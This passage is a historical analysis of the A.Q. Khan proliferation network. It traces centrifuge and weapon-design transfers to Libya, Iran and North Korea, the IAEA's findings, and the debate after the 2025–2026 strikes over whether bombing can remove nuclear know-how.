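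Khan met another senior official in late 1989 and again in January 1991, and this time they reached an agreement. Libya received some P-1 drawings and components that January, but no complete machines, and set up a committee of scientists in February to evaluate them. The deal went no further. Libya told the agency that its officials had thought Khan's information was worth less than they had paid, and that the 1992 United Nations embargo had prevented the rest of the deal. Crail mentions only the first reason. The second probably mattered too, because much of the equipment Libya had ordered was left in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the agency that they had seen this equipment and received some of it. An Associated Press story in Arab News omits the 1991 deal and describes an 11-year break in contacts after 1984.

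In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme. It went back to the network for the faster P-2, but in 1997 it received 20 assembled machines of the older P-1 model and most of the parts for another 200, without the magnets or the rotors, the parts that spin. That same year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), Khan agreed at meetings in Istanbul and Casablanca to sell Libya a complete bomb-making factory for about $100 million. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency did not publish a total in its 2008 report.

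The IAEA gave different dates for Libya's first success with these centrifuges. In June 2004 it recorded two successful high-speed tests, both between May and December 2002, and mentioned no earlier ones. In 2008 it wrote that, according to Libya, the first successful test of a single machine took place by October 2000. Both dates could be right if the 2002 tests were a second round, but the agency did not reconcile them. Libya therefore took about three or five years to get a ready-made centrifuge to run at speed, and it said it never put uranium into one.

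In late 2000 the Libyans began to install three small cascades, the largest designed for 64 machines. They had completed none by April 2002, when they decided to move the equipment to another site for security reasons. They had only 20 complete machines and, by Libya's account, no rotors for the rest, so they could not have filled the largest cascade.

Two P-2 centrifuges arrived in Libya in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more, later raising the order to 10,000, along with all the supporting equipment. Albright and Hinderstein calculated that the order required about a million parts, and that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. The network also offered continuing help with assembling and running the plant. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if it had persisted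 and nobody had exposed the network.

Parts for the P-2s began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. When Libya gave up the programme a year later, it had received no rotating parts for the 10,000 machines it had ordered, so none of them was complete. Inspectors who visited the stores in January 2004 found the components in unopened boxes. Tobey includes "advanced centrifuge rotors" in the cargo the Americans flew out that month. These rotors may have come from the two sample machines.

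A South African company had tried to make the missing rotors for the network and failed. Libya might have had to make them itself, in a machine shop that it bought through the network in late 2001. Albright and Hinderstein write that the shop was originally meant to replace broken centrifuges and add new ones once the network had delivered the first 10,000. As the network ran into trouble, the shop might also have had to make whatever the suppliers could not.

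Libya also had little uranium gas. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes from the network but received only about two, in September 2000 and February 2001. It could not make its own. In the 1980s it had bought a uranium-processing plant from a Japanese company, through an intermediary outside Khan's circle, but the plant came without assembly or operating instructions, and the equipment to produce the gas never arrived. Inspectors tried to trace the network's gas by comparing its impurities with those of known materials, but found no match. By 2008 they had established how the cylinders had travelled but not where the gas came from.

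### Drawings on disc and training abroad

Libya handed over little centrifuge documentation at first, in January 2004, including one P-2 drawing and one P-1 schematic. It later gave the inspectors another P-1 drawing, a hard drive and two compact discs. One disc held a full set of P-1 drawings, with manuals for assembling and testing the machine. The other held similar material for the P-2. If Libya had withheld the discs, the inspectors might never have learned that it had both complete designs. Libya said it had no more drawings, but inspectors could not verify this the way they had verified the number of drums.

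The discs also helped the agency trace the technology. Its specialists compared several versions of the drawings and found that they resembled early European centrifuge designs. The drawings also shared features with P-1 components that inspectors had seen in Iran. This supported the view that Libya and Iran had bought from the same source.

Libya said that foreign experts had trained its staff in supporting skills such as welding, gas handling and quality control, in courses held in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. It said nobody had given its technicians practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. On a visit to another African country, Libyan engineers studied a complete set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 P-2s, but the suppliers never shipped it. By August 2004 the inspectors had found nothing that conflicted with this account, though they were still investigating.

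Libya had unusually complete explicit knowledge of the centrifuges, but its teachers had left out the practice through which technicians acquire tacit knowledge. It is less clear how long the Libyans had the manuals, because the agency did not say in its June or August report when they received the discs.

*A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023) uses Swiss court records to study the centrifuge data and training that one Swiss family gave Libya. Albright considers this help critical to the Libyan programme and calls it "all but invisible to authorities" for many years before Libya disclosed it. If he means to include intelligence agencies, even their informants inside the network had told them little about what it was teaching.

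### The weapon documents

Libya received the papers on designing and building a bomb from the network in late 2001 or early 2002. According to *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China*, a *Washington Post* article (Warrick and Slevin, 2004), Libya handed them over in two white plastic shopping bags from an Islamabad clothing shop called Good Looks Tailor. Two weapons specialists who had examined the papers told the *Los Angeles Times* that one bag held about 100 production drawings and the other held hundreds of pages of handwritten notes and unclassified documents.

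The evidence that the design came from China is strong. A few of the papers contained Chinese text, and the two specialists recognised the warhead as one that China had tested in 1966, although someone had removed the identifying marks. The notes were in English, and at least four people had written them. The specialists thought they recorded a year-long course that Chinese experts had taught to Pakistanis. American officials had asked Beijing about such help during three presidencies and received denials and evasive answers, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show That, For Over Fifteen Years, Beijing Rebuffed U.S. Queries* (2004).

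Albright and Hinderstein report that the note-takers named their Chinese lecturers and made scornful remarks about the rival weapons programme under Munir Ahmad Khan. They infer that the note-takers worked for A.Q. Khan. If so, his staff were studying bomb design in the early 1980s.

The IAEA had the documents tested to find out when they were printed and where the paper came from. Interviews and information from Pakistan helped it eventually work out the likely origin and route of most of the contents. In its 2008 report, the agency did not name whoever had delivered the documents.

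Warrick and Slevin's sources said the papers contained most of what a bomb-maker would need but lacked a few key parts. Some investigators wondered whether the seller was holding these back for more money, while others thought the whole package was a free extra with the centrifuge order. A year later the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the plans were more complete than earlier accounts suggested, and its two specialists called them an excellent starting point for developing a warhead. The two assessments are compatible, since a design with gaps can still be a good starting point. Libya could not have used even a complete set soon, because it had no highly enriched uranium for a bomb and no missile able to carry a warhead of this design.

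It is unclear whether the CIA and MI6 knew about the documents before Libya disclosed them. John Wolf, a former American nonproliferation official, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was not sure whether the Americans or British had known before Libya decided to give up its programme. Kelley writes that Western agencies had a good view of Libya's dealings with the network, but were all surprised to learn that the network had supplied bomb drawings and instructions. Kelley was an inspector, not an intelligence officer, so his account isn't conclusive, but it makes it more likely that the agencies missed the sale.

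Libya told the IAEA that it had done nothing with the papers and had not even assessed whether they were credible or useful. Its scientists said they had not seriously studied them and did not know anything was missing. In June 2004 the agency called this "surprising", given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. It thought Libya would logically have found out whether its industry could use the information and what else it would need. An American official suggested to Warrick and Slevin that the scientists might have put off work on the bomb until other parts of the programme were further along, since Libya had no suitable missile. That would explain why nobody built anything, but it does not really explain why nobody checked what Libya had received.

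In January and April 2004 the inspectors visited more than two dozen sites to look for evidence against Libya's statement, including missile plants, universities and institutes for casting and welding. They also visited installations of the Great Man-Made River, a huge water-supply project that press reports had persistently linked to secret weapons, and found only water-supply facilities. Some of the other sites had machine tools or laboratories that could have supported weapon work, but none had equipment dedicated to making bomb components. In 2008 the agency concluded that Libya could not make such components and reported no sign of work on a weapon.

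These visits are good evidence that Libya had not started to build a bomb. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone had studied the papers, because a scientist can read a document without leaving a trace in a workshop. The "not inconsistent" grade therefore fits the evidence.

The inspectors also could not rule out further copies. Libya insisted that it had never had any other weapon documents and that none of the weapon information had come in electronic form, as the centrifuge designs had. The IAEA replied that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such statements. Someone familiar with the papers told Warrick and Slevin that many of them were "copies of copies of copies", so other sets must have existed at some point. Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* reported that in 2004 an IAEA spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, still wanted to make certain that neither Libya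 nor its suppliers had passed the design on.

The agency had good reason to worry about the suppliers, since investigators later found weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss middlemen, according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*. Some journalists then attributed this material to Libya. The Independent's *Blueprint for nuclear bomb on internet, warns UN* opened by stating that Libya had received its bomb blueprint electronically, and Reuters reported that Libya had obtained more sophisticated weapon information than anyone had known. In the 2008 report, ElBaradei wrote that network members held substantial information on making a weapon and that some of what came from the network existed in electronic form, but he made neither of the journalists' claims. The agency had found no evidence that Libya received weapon designs electronically, though it could not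 exclude the possibility.

### The plutonium plans

Libya also had designs for producing plutonium, which came from another supplier. In December 2006 it showed inspectors two boxes of microfiches, which are sheets of film holding miniature copies of documents. Libya said it received them in the mid- to late 1980s from the intermediary who arranged the purchase of its Japanese uranium plant. The films contained detailed designs for four facilities. One would have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, and the others would have made fuel, examined used fuel and treated waste.

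The inspectors identified some of the engineering companies involved and interviewed engineers who had worked for one of them. The engineers remembered drawing up the designs in 1986. Their employers had told them that the work was secret and that the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the customer was. According to Crail, a senior official close to the IAEA confirmed that the companies were German.

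The set lacked the core and most sensitive parts of the designs, and the numbering of the boxes suggested that some were missing. Reuters reported the missing boxes in a story about the Khan network but did not mention that a different intermediary had supplied the material, so a reader could easily have assumed that Khan had sold Libya a plutonium plant. Libya said it had shown the inspectors everything it had received, and they found no equipment or building connected with the designs. The agency returned Libya to routine inspections in September 2008 but said it would keep looking into the missing material, in Libya and elsewhere.

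## What inspectors found in Iran

Iran bought its first centrifuge technology in 1987, ten years before Libya received a complete machine. Unlike Libya, it never opened its files. It made a declaration in October 2003 and then produced papers and witnesses a few at a time, while the IAEA's board and later the UN Security Council pressed for more. In January 2005 Iranian officials showed inspectors a handwritten page listing what an intermediary had offered them in 1987, but they did not hand over a copy until October 2007.

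The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) describes a larger batch of papers and the agency's first interviews with two Iranians who had dealt with the network. The agency's head of inspections wrote an update in January 2006, which the UN secretary-general passed to the Security Council in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006). By August 2007 the agency was still waiting for basic facts about shipments in the 1990s. It then agreed on a timetable with Iran, printed in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2007), under which Iran would take up most subjects only after the agency had closed the previous one. The centrifuge purchases came early in the timetable. The agency published its findings on them that November in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards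 Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (IAEA, 2007), where it called Iran's cooperation "reactive rather than proactive". It rated Iran's statements as "consistent" or the weaker "not inconsistent", the same phrases it later used for Libya.

### The first purchase

Iranian officials told the agency they had turned to the black market in the mid-1980s because they could not get enrichment technology any other way. Western companies had never fulfilled the contracts they signed before the 1979 revolution, and talks with several other countries had failed. On 28 February 1987 the president of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran wrote to the prime minister about the plan and asked for complete confidentiality, and the prime minister endorsed the letter on 5 March. Iran said no other institution, military or civilian, had taken part in the decision.

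The intermediary's handwritten offer listed a dismantled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, workshop equipment, and the means to turn uranium gas into metal and cast it. Iran said the network had delivered only some parts of two dismantled P-1 centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. It said it had bought several of the other items directly from other suppliers. The agency judged this account of the purchase consistent with its own investigations and with what it had learned from members of the network.

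Iran had the parts of two centrifuges, but its documents contained the explicit knowledge for a whole enrichment plant. It showed inspectors more than 60 documents, some of them from the late 1970s, when Khan was still setting up his plant at Kahuta. They included detailed drawings of the P-1's parts, instructions for making and assembling them, and layouts for cascades and for a small plant of 2,000 machines.

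Iran did little with the drawings at first. By its account, three researchers worked on the project from 1987 to 1993. They tried to understand how centrifuges behave, how to assemble one and how to make the parts in Iran, and they never asked the network for help when they got stuck. The agency called this account "not inconsistent" with its findings. Three people could hardly have built an enrichment programme even with the best teachers, so those six years do not show that drawings are useless without a teacher.

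### Parts that Libya had ordered

The second deal began in 1993. Iran said the network had approached an Iranian company unprompted and that the offer had reached the atomic energy organisation through the head of the state planning office. Members of the network remembered the events differently, and the agency could not confirm who had approached whom. Iran had shipping papers for the deliveries but no record of the meetings that led to them.

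Between 1994 and 1996 the network delivered P-1 centrifuge parts to Iran, including about 500 sets of components. The agency concluded that Libya had ordered most of the goods before its 1991 deal fell through. The network could divert them to Iran because both customers were buying the same type of centrifuge.

Many of the parts the network supplied were of poor quality. Iranian officials met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999, and Iran said its officials used the meetings to complain about quality and ask how to get the centrifuges to work. Iran's own workshops also had trouble making parts, and the machines its engineers assembled were unreliable. The agency had good grounds for believing this because it knew what technical questions the Iranians had asked the network.

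These years are a better test of the purchases' value than the three researchers' efforts. Iran now had drawings, hundreds of sets of parts and sellers it could consult, but it still had no success to report until the end of the 1990s. Faulty parts and lack of skill both contributed to the delay, though the agency's published findings don't show how much each contributed. Staffing mattered too, as Iran kept the team small until 1997. Around 1998 it started additional studies at Amir Kabir University in Tehran, and the first successful P-1 tests followed soon afterwards.

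Iran then chose Natanz as the site for a full plant, bought more from abroad and had domestic workshops make the components. Military industrial organisations owned most of these workshops. Iran later voluntarily suspended enrichment while negotiating over its programme, but ended the suspension in January 2006. At the end of that month, inspectors had seen no one installing or assembling centrifuges. On 3 November 2007, they verified that Iran had finished 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each at Natanz, 2,952 in total, and had fed uranium gas into all the cascades.

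Twenty years had passed since the first drawings arrived, but that is a poor measure of how long it takes to turn a centrifuge design into a plant, because it includes six years of work by three people and a suspension that Iran adopted for political reasons. Once the engineers had a working machine and permission to build, they installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges in less than two years. However, the plant was not running well. Operators were feeding it less gas than the agency expected for a plant of that design, and inspectors had measured enrichment of no more than 4.0 per cent, against the 4.8 per cent that Iran reported. Both levels are in the range for power-station fuel.

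### The P-2 drawings

At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of general drawings of the faster P-2 centrifuge. Iran said the drawings were compensation for the poor P-1 parts, and key members of the network confirmed this. According to Iran, nobody worked on the P-2 for the next six years. Current and former heads of its atomic energy organisation told the agency that Iran did not yet have the technical and scientific ability to make such a machine.

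That is somewhat believable, because Iran's engineers were failing with the simpler P-1 at the time and, by Iran's account, the P-2 drawings came without supporting specifications. The agency also searched for purchases that would reveal a hidden P-2 programme. In 2005 it had information suggesting that the network had delivered P-2 components as well as drawings, and it asked Iran to check again. Two years later it had not been able to substantiate this and had no other credible evidence that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or parts in those years.

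In 2005, Iran gave the inspectors no evidence to support its claim of a long pause. It also maintained that it had not discussed the P-2's design with the intermediaries at any meeting between 1996 and 1999. If that is true, Iranian officials spent three years questioning the people who had supplied the P-2 plans about the less advanced P-1.

Iran's work on the P-2 from 2002 raised further doubts. The atomic energy organisation hired a private company that year to make a modified version and ended the contract in March 2003, though the company's owner said he had continued until June on his own initiative. Iran acknowledged that a workshop on a defence ministry industrial site had made rotors for the P-2, the part that one of Khan's suppliers had failed to make for Libya. The company's owner also acquired 150 magnets for the machine and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers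 cancelled the orders. Such large orders are hard to explain as supplies for a short research project.

Such rapid progress could mean that somebody had been studying the drawings before 2002, or that Iran's engineers had by then learned enough from the P-1 to understand them, as Iran's explanation requires. The agency visited the workshop in 2004 and later examined the contract, progress reports and logbooks. In November 2007 it judged Iran's statements about the content of its declared P-2 work consistent with its findings. This solidly supports Iran's account of what the company did in 2002 and 2003, but the evidence about earlier years is weaker. Secretly manufacturing P-2s would probably have left a trail of purchases, but privately studying the drawings, like studying Libya's weapon papers, would not.

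### Fifteen pages on uranium metal

One of the documents that Iran showed inspectors in 2005 explained, in 15 pages, how to convert uranium gas into metal in small quantities and cast the metal into hemispheres. Hemispheres of enriched uranium metal are bomb components, and Iran did not need them for its stated aim of making fuel for power reactors. The agency's update of January 2006 described the document as "related to the fabrication of nuclear weapon components". The network had therefore given Iran information about making a bomb as well as about enriching uranium.

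The document was much less than a weapon design. The same update noted that it contained no dimensions or other specifications for the finished pieces. Libya's papers, by comparison, included production drawings of a warhead.

Iran said the document had arrived with the P-1 papers in 1987, on the network's initiative, and that its atomic energy organisation had never asked for it. The intermediary's handwritten page also mentions equipment for converting and casting uranium, which Iran said it did not pursue. Other evidence makes an unsolicited gift plausible. The Iraqi memo of 1990 describes an intermediary volunteering a weapon design, and some investigators thought Libya's weapon papers were a free extra. Iran's later behaviour was less reassuring. In January 2006 it refused to give inspectors a copy and let them only reread the document and seal it. It gave them a copy in November 2007,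 and the agency sent it to Pakistan, the presumed country of origin, for comment. A government under suspicion has reason to hold back such a document however it got it, so the delay does not prove that Iran had asked for it.

As of 2007, the agency had seen no sign that Iran had carried out the work described in the document. Iran had made some uranium metal in laboratory experiments that started from a different compound. It had also declared plans for a small production line, which it never built.

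The agency returned to the subject eight years later, after Iran and six world powers had agreed on limits to Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reported no indications of activities that the agency could trace directly to the uranium metal document or to weapon design information from the network. Earlier intelligence had suggested that Iran might have received such design information in the early 1990s, but the agency did not establish whether it ever had.

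The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that some activities had continued afterwards. None had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. Iran denied ever having such a programme.

Some of the expertise may have come from outside the Khan network. A foreign specialist who had spent much of a career in another country's nuclear weapons programme was in Iran between 1996 and 2001. Iran confirmed the visits but said they concerned the production of tiny industrial diamonds. The agency thought Iran could have benefited from the specialist's knowledge of explosives. In 2012, inspectors asked to see a location at Parchin, a military complex where the agency suspected explosive tests. Iran then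 rebuilt or demolished much of that location, which the agency wrote had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

### From Khan's machines to Iran's

The centrifuges that Iran later built in quantity still owed a good deal to what it had bought. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* gives the number of cascades in the main Natanz plant shortly before the strikes of June 2025:

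| Iranian model | Descent | Cascades installed | Cascades operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Iran's version of the P-1 | 36 | 36 |
| IR-2 | Adapted from the P-2 | 39 | 31 |
| IR-4 | Later Iranian development | 23 | 12 |
| IR-6 | Later Iranian development | 4 | 4 |

More than a third of the plant's cascades thus still used the centrifuge that Iran had bought in pieces 38 years earlier, whose design came from Urenco by way of Pakistan. More of the cascades used the IR-2, which was developed from drawings that the network had given Iran for free in 1996.

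The newer machines are also evidence of what Iranian engineers had learned for themselves. The company that worked on the P-2 in 2002 was already modifying the design, not just copying it, and in November 2007 Iran told the agency that it was running mechanical tests on a "new generation" of centrifuge. By then Iran had people who could change a centrifuge design, a skill that no seller had supplied in 1987. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the P-2 survives in the IR-4 and IR-6.

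### After the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, but the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

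A second war began on 28 February 2026. It brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By November the large-scale fighting had mostly stopped without a settlement. The US vice president, JD Vance, had demanded a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition of peace. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, rejected a related demand that Iran send its enriched uranium abroad, vowing not to part with "a single atom" of it, quoted in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

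Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where that uranium is. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026 were at the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). In 2007 inspectors could count the centrifuges at Natanz cascade by cascade, but Malay Mail (2026) reported that Iran had an unknown number in storage at unknown locations. There may also be a whole plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment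 plant, its report says* (2026).

Estimates of the damage vary partly because people are measuring different things. Otago Daily Times' *Is Tehran actually holding any cards?* contrasts President Trump's claim that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme with a US military assessment that they had probably set it back by one or two years. It also cites a finding by the Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's research group in Washington, that Iran could no longer make centrifuges in significant numbers. The Jerusalem Post argues that the programme has suffered far more than some critics admit, and that Iran has made no real progress in rebuilding the facilities it would need to turn uranium into a usable weapon. Even very heavy damage could set the programme back by only one or two years if the people who built the plants can rebuild them.

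### Whether bombing can remove knowledge

In October 2025, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the damage severe but told an interviewer that Iran's technical know-how "hasn't vanished" and that Iran could rebuild its centrifuges, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Iran's government agrees. In *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026), the state broadcaster Press TV reported an official's vow that Iran would keep its programme despite attacks on its facilities and scientists. Some of Iran's opponents also agree. Former senior intelligence and security officials interviewed for Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) said that Iran still had the expertise to rebuild, along with enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges.

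Israel had also tried to remove the expertise. It reportedly killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025, and its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, argued that losing senior people would seriously harm Iran's ability to recover. Agahi (2026) disagrees in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* She writes that killing experts may slow the work, but it leaves in place the institutions that trained them and whatever they had already taught others. Other specialists similarly objected at the time that Iran had more scientists who could continue the work, though it would need time to replace the most experienced.

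Agahi's main example is weaker than her argument. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, was assassinated in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment, wider use of advanced centrifuges and less access for inspectors if sanctions relief did not come. The law is evidence of political will, but weak evidence about whether anyone could do Fakhrizadeh's job. The IAEA had linked him to suspected weapons research, whereas the law concerned enrichment, which other people ran.

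Zarka's argument would have been much stronger in 1990, when three researchers held most of whatever Iran had learned about the P-1. By 2025 Iran had run thousands of centrifuges for years and designed new ones, and the skills this required must have been spread across a large workforce. The IAEA found that weapon work had not gone beyond studies, and fewer people are likely to have practised it, so it may be more vulnerable. Neither kind of attack removes much explicit knowledge, since Iran had every opportunity to copy its drawings.

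Enriching uranium takes machines as well as knowledge, and engineers need workshops and materials to build those machines. The finding that Iran could not make many centrifuges after the first strikes illustrates this. The main dispute is over how quickly experienced people could replace what they have lost. The best evidence would be the pace of rebuilding, but inspectors are not there to see it.

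Agahi looks for an alternative in the response to the Soviet Union's collapse. The United States and its partners feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills, so they paid for civilian research and set up a centre in 1992 to offer the scientists peaceful work. They expected the scientists to remember how to build a bomb. But those programmes depended on governments willing to accept help, and in November 2026 Iran was still under an American naval blockade.

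## North Korea, where the evidence is testimony

The public evidence about North Korea's purchases from the Khan network is mostly what a few people have said, and the two who knew most, Khan and Musharraf, eventually blamed each other. In Libya and Iran, inspectors could compare people's statements with machines, drawings and shipping papers. They have never been able to do so for North Korea's purchases. The IAEA's inspectors there had the job of monitoring plants connected with plutonium, not looking for centrifuges, and they have not returned since leaving in April 2009, when the government stopped cooperating.

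### Musharraf and Khan

Khan's confession of February 2004 covered North Korea as well as Iran and Libya. He took sole responsibility, and Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. In September 2005 Musharraf told the *New York Times* that Khan had illegally sent North Korea more than a dozen centrifuges, VOA reported. In an interview with the Japanese news agency Kyodo the same year, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea*, he said that Khan had passed on complete machines and parts, but that he could not remember how many. In his 2006 memoir he gave the figure as about two dozen. According to Crail (2010), *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, Musharraf also listed both P-1s and P-2s and dated the transfer to 2000.

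Musharraf had commanded the army since 1998, so if that date is right, the machines left while he was in command. Blaming Khan alone protected both the army and himself. He also played down the damage, telling Kyodo that any uranium gas Khan had sent was "immaterial" because a real programme needs tons of it. But a Pakistani political scientist told VOA that admitting the transfer would hurt the country's chances of buying nuclear power stations from the West. Musharraf had little reason to invent the sale, so it is the most believable part of his testimony and much more reliable than his claim that the army knew nothing.

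Khan withdrew his confession in July 2008. In an Associated Press interview carried in CBS News' *Khan*, he said that a North Korean plane had collected used P-1 centrifuges in 2000, that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading, and that the army had "complete knowledge" of it. He was less definite about Musharraf, saying only that the shipment "must have gone with his consent". Musharraf's spokesman called it all lies. When asked about his own part on Pakistani television later that day, Khan said only that the centrifuges had been picked up from Kahuta, according to Dawn.

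Khan said that friends, including a leading politician of the ruling party, had persuaded him in 2004 that taking the blame was in the national interest, and that he had been promised his freedom in return. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-nuclear chief alleges army role* reports that he was campaigning for his release when he retracted the confession. He had something to gain from both versions, since the confession came with a pardon and the retraction put pressure on the people still confining him.

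Khan's fullest account is in documents and letters that he gave to Simon Henderson, a former British journalist. Smith and Warrick (2009) described them in the *Washington Post*, which established that Khan had produced the documents but could not corroborate their contents. Khan wrote that he had his staff prepare 20 outdated P-1s, with an army chief's approval and after North Korea had paid, and that the North Koreans then asked for four P-2s as well.

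That makes 24, the same two dozen as in Musharraf's memoir, but the two men are not independent witnesses, and the number may well come from Khan alone. Musharraf had told the *New York Times* that his information came from two years of interrogating Khan. Khan told television viewers in 2008 that Musharraf's book had already revealed the secret.

Outsiders can check a few of Khan's other claims. He wrote that North Korea had built its own plant to make uranium gas, which the country had always denied it could produce. In November 2010, less than a year after the *Post* published his account, North Korean officials admitted for the first time that they could make the gas. Khan's belief that North Korea might have had 3,000 or more centrifuges by 2002 is harder to accept.

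Khan also released a letter dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a secretary of North Korea's ruling party. The writer mentions payments of $3 million to one Pakistani officer and $500,000 and some jewellery to another. He asks Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to an embassy official for the flight home, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK*. Both officers, including former army chief Jehangir Karamat, called the report "totally false", according to The Express Tribune's *N Korea bribed Pakistan for nuclear secrets* (2011).

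Henderson, who passed the letter to the *Post*, said he lacked the resources to verify it, according to DW's *Nuclear conspiracy*. Western intelligence officials reportedly believed it was accurate. Arms Control Wonk (2011) argues that the use of English is not suspicious, because Khan wrote his own sales pitches in English, and that the letter needed no code, because a trusted courier carried it by hand. Its main purpose seems to have been to introduce a new North Korean representative in Pakistan. A forger would be less likely to choose such a dull subject, though a skilled one might have done so to make the letter more believable.

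### The former inspector

Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's inspections, had much less at stake than either man. In *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020), he writes that North Korea began its own research in the late 1980s, ran into difficulties, and after 1997 received two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges from Pakistan, with other equipment and a little uranium gas, which he calls "a starter kit". Based on the usual pace of such work, he estimates that North Korea could not have had even a small demonstration plant before 2005, so Khan's figure for 2002 looks too high.

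Heinonen's judgement is valuable, but he cites Musharraf's memoir for the transfer itself, so he does not independently confirm it. He also notes that other authors date the delivery of the machines to 2000 or 2002. He writes that North Korean uranium gas reached Libya through Pakistan, whereas the closing report on Libya from the IAEA, his former employer, left the origin of the gas open.

American intelligence agencies had other sources, but the public knows their conclusions mainly through officials and summaries. In March 2004 the *New York Times* reported on a classified history of Khan's dealings with North Korea. Officials said that some of the factories and middlemen that supplied Libya had also supplied parts to North Korea. By 2007 the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire enrichment technology for weapons, but they admitted that the North's progress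 "remains unknown", as quoted in the Belfer Center's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*.

### Ten North Koreans at Kahuta

The training North Koreans received in Pakistan may have mattered more than the centrifuges they were given. Khan wrote that he visited North Korea in 1994, at the request of Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto and senior army officers, and negotiated the purchase of ten Nodong missiles and related technology for $150 million. Ten North Korean experts then lived inside the Kahuta complex. By his account, they could visit every workshop and talk freely with the scientists and engineers, including those working on the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. He said they asked for the four P-2s because they had become familiar with the machine while working in the plant. Khan said Pakistan also gave North Korea drawings, machinery and technical advice for at least six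 years.

Musharraf's memoir partly supports this. He wrote that in 1999 he heard reports of North Korean nuclear experts receiving secret briefings on centrifuges at the laboratory, and that Khan denied it when questioned. If Khan's later account is true, either he lied to Musharraf, who was then army chief, or the army already knew. North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations told Smith and Warrick that his country had never discussed uranium with Khan in Pakistan.

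Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, conclude that Khan's experts gave North Korea "far more tutoring" in making centrifuges than they gave Iran. The rest of the record is consistent with this. Iran's officials questioned middlemen at meetings, and Libya's technicians said nobody had trained them to assemble or run a centrifuge. The North Koreans apparently spent years beside people who worked on centrifuges every day, which is how engineers pick up tacit knowledge. Albright and Brannan also think that North Korea skipped the P-1 and went straight to the better P-2, which Iran had put aside for six years as too difficult.

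It is hard to say how much of North Korea's later success came from this teaching. Its engineers already had far more experience with reactors and uranium processing than Iran's, and had worked on enrichment for some years before the first Pakistani centrifuges arrived.

### Hecker at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010, North Korea showed three visitors from Stanford University an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. One of them was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The American diplomat Jack Pritchard had visited earlier that month and urged officials to let inspectors, or at least Hecker, see the plant.

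In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes visiting a building he had last seen in 2008, when it was a disused fuel workshop. He had expected a few small cascades, but from an observation area he looked down on more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows. The chief process engineer told him there were 2,000, in six cascades. Hecker called the control room "astonishingly modern" compared with the rest of Yongbyon. The hosts did not allow photographs, answered as few questions as they could and hurried the visitors along.

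They told him that construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days earlier, and that the plant was already running and making fuel for a small power reactor. They said North Korea had made every component itself. The engineer denied that the machines were P-1s and said North Korea had modelled them on those at a Japanese plant and at Almelo, the Urenco plant that Khan had visited without clearance in 1972.

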